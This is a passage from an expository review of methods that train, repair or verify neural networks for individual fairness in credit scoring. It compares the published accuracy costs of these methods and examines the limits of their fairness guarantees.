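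Finding the worst neighbour is the hard part. SenSR, the training method Yurochkin and colleagues proposed along with their sensitive-subspace metric, uses a gradient search, which can stop at a local maximum. Benussi and colleagues instead solve a mixed-integer program with xᵢ fixed, once for each training applicant in every pass through the data. In their tests, SenSR trained each network in 22 seconds or less, while the solver-based method took about three hours on average and nearly twelve hours for the slowest network.

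Neither method guarantees fairness for every pair, because the penalty covers only the neighbours of training applicants. If a lender had no past customers near the steep part of the toy score, the penalty would not apply there. Benussi and colleagues claim that their method is guaranteed to beat SenSR up to the ε used in training, but this doesn't follow, because even an exact solver finds only the worst neighbours of the training applicants, and the weight updates may not reach the lowest possible loss.

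They evaluated the method by running their verifier on the trained networks at ε = 0.2. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified gap was on average 27,739 times smaller than SenSR's and 78,598 times smaller than that of networks whose only safeguard was omitting the protected attributes.

These factors exaggerate the practical difference. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so an average factor of 78,598 requires at least one network with a certified gap of about 0.000013 or less, and the solver's precision was 0.00001. The largest fairly trained network, with 100 hidden units, gives a more informative comparison. Its certified gap on census data was 0.00072, compared with 0.042 for the same network trained with SenSR, a factor of 58. For most purposes, a difference of 0.042 in score is already small.

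A tiny gap can also come from moving all the scores closer to 0.5, as in the rescaled toy model. The ordinary loss discourages this because it is lower when scores are confident and correct, but a lender that trains this way should still test calibration.

### Penalising the whole range of scores

Khedr and Shoukry want a penalty that does not depend on where the training data lie, and therefore start from the worst-case gap. Computing this gap exactly during training would take too long, so they use an upper bound obtained from two copies of the network.

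The published formula for this bound omits the similarity condition, so the bound covers every pair of inputs, however different, and limits the whole range of the model's scores. Khedr and Shoukry correctly prove that the model is fair if the bound reaches zero, but such a model gives every input the same score. For any useful model, the guarantee has to come from running their verifier after training.

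The penalty still works well in practice. The table compares the ordinarily trained networks from the verification tests with networks of the same size trained with the penalty. People counted as similar could differ slightly in their numerical features.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Fair regions, ordinary training | Fair regions, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
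| US census income | 84.6% | 82.3% | 6.4% | 100% |
| German credit | 75.3% | 73.0% | 8.6% | 95.1% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.6% | 79.9% | 6.9% | 51.9% |

By the boundary argument, the census network can pass in every region only if categories such as occupation and marital status determine its output. It was still right 82.3% of the time, compared with about 76% for predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000.

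The law school network lost nearly eight points of accuracy and still had violating pairs in almost half the regions. The share of people it labelled positive fell from 21.5% to 9.1%. Khedr and Shoukry report this share because a network that gives everyone the same label would count as perfectly fair. They also tried a penalty on the worst neighbours of training points, which did better on the law school data, with 78.5% of regions fair, but worse on the census data, with 61.9%.

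### Randomising the protected attribute

*Correct-By-Construction* instead starts with a fair network and aims to keep it fair during training. It counts two people as similar only if they differ only in the protected attribute, and it requires the network to give them the same label.

The first step is to give the network very small random weights and run Biswas and Rajan's verifier on it. The starting network passed on all six datasets, and each check took between 2 and 38 minutes. A network with such small weights is easy to verify because its output is nearly constant. Before training, the census network was 75.4% accurate, about the same as a model that predicts a low income for everyone.

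During training, the method randomly replaces each person's protected attribute with a different value, with a fixed probability. It sets this probability to cancel out, on average, the weight changes that would make the model's output depend on the attribute.

However, updates that cancel on average can still leave a network unfair. Suppose the attribute takes the values −1 and 1, and its weight in a simple one-layer model starts at zero. Random values are equally likely to push this weight up or down, but in a batch of 64 people whose pushes are equally strong, the pushes cancel exactly only about 10% of the time. Otherwise the weight moves away from zero and the score depends on the attribute. The paper shows that large samples make a large drift unlikely, but it does not prove that there is no drift. Its proof also assumes that each update is so small that a linear approximation is exact.

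The method nevertheless did very well in tests. On the law school data, changing a person's recorded gender changed the predicted label for 74% of the test set after ordinary training and for nobody after training with the new method, while accuracy stayed at 84.4%. Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with the largest loss, 4.8 points, on COMPAS. Training on census data took 2% longer than ordinary training, and the method also worked on a network with about 8.4 million parameters.

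The paper does not compare its method with deleting the attribute. Deletion satisfies the same definition for a network of any size, so a lender that wants only this kind of fairness should try it first.

### Repairing a trained network

A lender that bought its model from another company may have no access to the training data, but it can try to repair the model by changing a few of its weights.

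REGLO, the method of Fu and colleagues, searches a ReLU network for linear pieces steep enough to contain a violation. It then finds the smallest change to the last layer's weights that makes those pieces satisfy the condition. Changing only the last layer does not move the boundaries between pieces. The repair may make other pieces too steep, so REGLO repeats both steps until a complete search finds none. That result proves the condition for every pair in X.

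A repair always exists, because setting the last layer's weights to zero makes the network constant. Finding a less drastic one can take a lot of computation, since a large network may have an enormous number of pieces.

In their test on German credit data, Fu and colleagues allowed only age to differ between similar people and aimed for a difference of at most 0.01 in the network's raw output. They found steep areas by random sampling instead of the full search and repaired 30 of them, so the proof for every pair doesn't apply. The verified upper bound on the difference fell from 12.5 to 0.29, and the largest difference an attack could find fell from 1.31 to 0.028. Since 0.028 is more than 0.01, the repaired network still had at least one violating pair, although the paper gives the violation rate as 0.0%.

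Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, set a more limited goal. They choose 100 people from the training data and guarantee that everyone similar to any one of them gets the same label as that person. Their method, ProF, has three steps:

1. For each of the 100 people, compute a range for every unit in the last hidden layer that covers all similar inputs.
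2. Adjust the earlier layers to narrow these ranges, using a small set of training records to preserve accuracy.
3. Solve a mixed-integer linear program for the smallest change to the final layer that puts each person's whole set of similar inputs on one side of the cut-off.

The test networks came from earlier work on verification, including Biswas and Rajan's collection of small networks. Before the repair, 9.2% of the chosen people had a similar counterpart with a different label, and afterwards none did. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, and the repair took 18 seconds on average.

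The benefit extended well beyond those 100 people. Among 100,000 inputs drawn at random from the input space, the average share with a differently labelled counterpart fell from 4.79% to 0.33%, so the repaired networks still do not, in general, satisfy the condition for every pair. In these tests similar people differed only in one protected attribute, so deleting that attribute would have removed every violation. ProF is more useful when other features may vary too. For example, when the working week could also differ by an hour, ProF still removed about nine in ten violations in random samples.

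### Building the limits into the network

Analysing a large network is the hardest part of proving that the condition holds for every pair of inputs. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) avoids this analysis by adding two small networks to the main one. The main network computes a list of features, and the small networks set a lower and an upper limit for each. A clipping step moves any feature outside its limits to the nearest limit, and a linear layer turns the clipped features into the output.

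For example, suppose the lower limit on an applicant's score is 0.1 + 0.6x and the upper limit is 0.2 + 0.6x, where x is repayment capacity. However the main network uses the protected attribute, two applicants with the same capacity get scores at most 0.1 apart, and two whose capacities differ by 0.01 get scores at most 0.106 apart. This makes checking easier because the proof uses only the limits, so it is the same for a main network of any size.

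During training, a solver searches for violating pairs allowed by these limits, and the method penalises the pairs the solver finds. A final phase keeps adjusting the weights until the solver proves that none remain. Because the solver ignores the main network, it may include violating pairs that this network would never produce, so training can restrict the model more than necessary.

Every fair network that Francobaldi and colleagues report passed this final check, so their fairness is guaranteed over the whole input space. The experiments used data on reoffending, crime rates and law school, and counted people as similar if they differed only in race. The main networks were small, with two layers of 32 ReLU units followed by a layer of 8 linear units. Francobaldi and colleagues report accuracy close to that of an unconstrained network and higher than that of networks trained with Khedr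 and Shoukry's penalty.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the tolerance, which applies to the logit instead of the score. The tolerances on the COMPAS data were logit differences of 0.2 to 1, which correspond to score differences of at most 0.05 to 0.24. On the law school data they were 1 to 5. With a logit difference of 5, two people's scores can differ by as much as 0.85, so the loosest of these guarantees is very weak.

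They also tested the condition with a metric under which every feature can vary. The task was to decide whether an image shows a handwritten zero, and two images were similar if no pixel differed by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 1. An unconstrained network had an accuracy of 99.6%. With the guarantee, accuracy was 98.8% at ε = 0.01 and 95.9% at ε = 0.1. Some loss is expected, because larger neighbourhoods leave the model less freedom.

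### What a guarantee costs in accuracy

Several of these methods were tested on the same German credit records. About 70% of the people in those records are good credit risks, so a model that approves everyone is about 70% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What the test established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khedr and Shoukry, strongest penalty | 75.3% | 66.3% | Every region fair |
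| Fu and colleagues, all ages | 76.6% | 75.6% | Raw outputs at most 0.29 apart; target 0.01 |
| Fu and colleagues, ages 25 to 54 | 76.6% | 69.3% | Raw outputs at most 0.039 apart; target 0.01 |
| Ma and colleagues, gender or age | 72.7% | 69.7% | Fair around 100 people |
| *Correct-By-Construction*, age | 75.5% | 75.5% | No violation among test records |

The papers use different test sets and definitions of similarity, so small differences between rows mean little. But three of the five repaired or retrained networks were no more accurate than a rule that approves everyone. Khedr and Shoukry's strongest penalty made the network fair in every region but less accurate than that rule. With a weaker penalty, 98.8% of regions were fair and accuracy was 72.6%.

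The networks that Ma and colleagues repaired had the same accuracy for both protected attributes and no violations in random samples. A model that approves everyone would also produce these results, so anyone considering such a repair should check how many applicants the repaired model refuses.

Accuracy on past records is also an imperfect measure of how much enforcing fairness worsens a model. Benussi and colleagues found that omission gave clearly better ordinary accuracy than SenSR or their own method, but both of those methods did slightly better on balanced accuracy, which gives good and bad outcomes equal weight. They suggest that bias in the recorded outcomes may partly explain this. If past decisions were discriminatory, a model that matches them less closely may be an improvement.

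Accuracy counts only labels, so it can also miss a real drawback. Suppose the toy model's score at a = 0 equals each applicant's chance of repaying. That chance is 0.2 up to capacity 0.50, then rises steeply to 0.8 at 0.55 and stays there. A lender that ignores a and uses these chances as scores is fair at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.12.

If a regulator lowers δ to 0.01, the score can rise by only about 0.01 for each 0.01 of capacity. The lender could spread the rise evenly from capacity 0.225 to 0.825. The score still crosses 0.5 at capacity 0.525, so the lender makes the same decisions as before with the same accuracy. But an applicant with capacity 0.45 now scores 0.425, although their chance of repaying is 0.2. If every capacity is equally common, the average error in the score is about 0.08. A lender that sets interest rates from the score would overcharge some borrowers and undercharge others.

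At δ = 0, only a constant score satisfies the condition in this example. If the lender gives everyone a score of 0.485, the average chance of repaying, the average error rises to about 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender then refuses every applicant.
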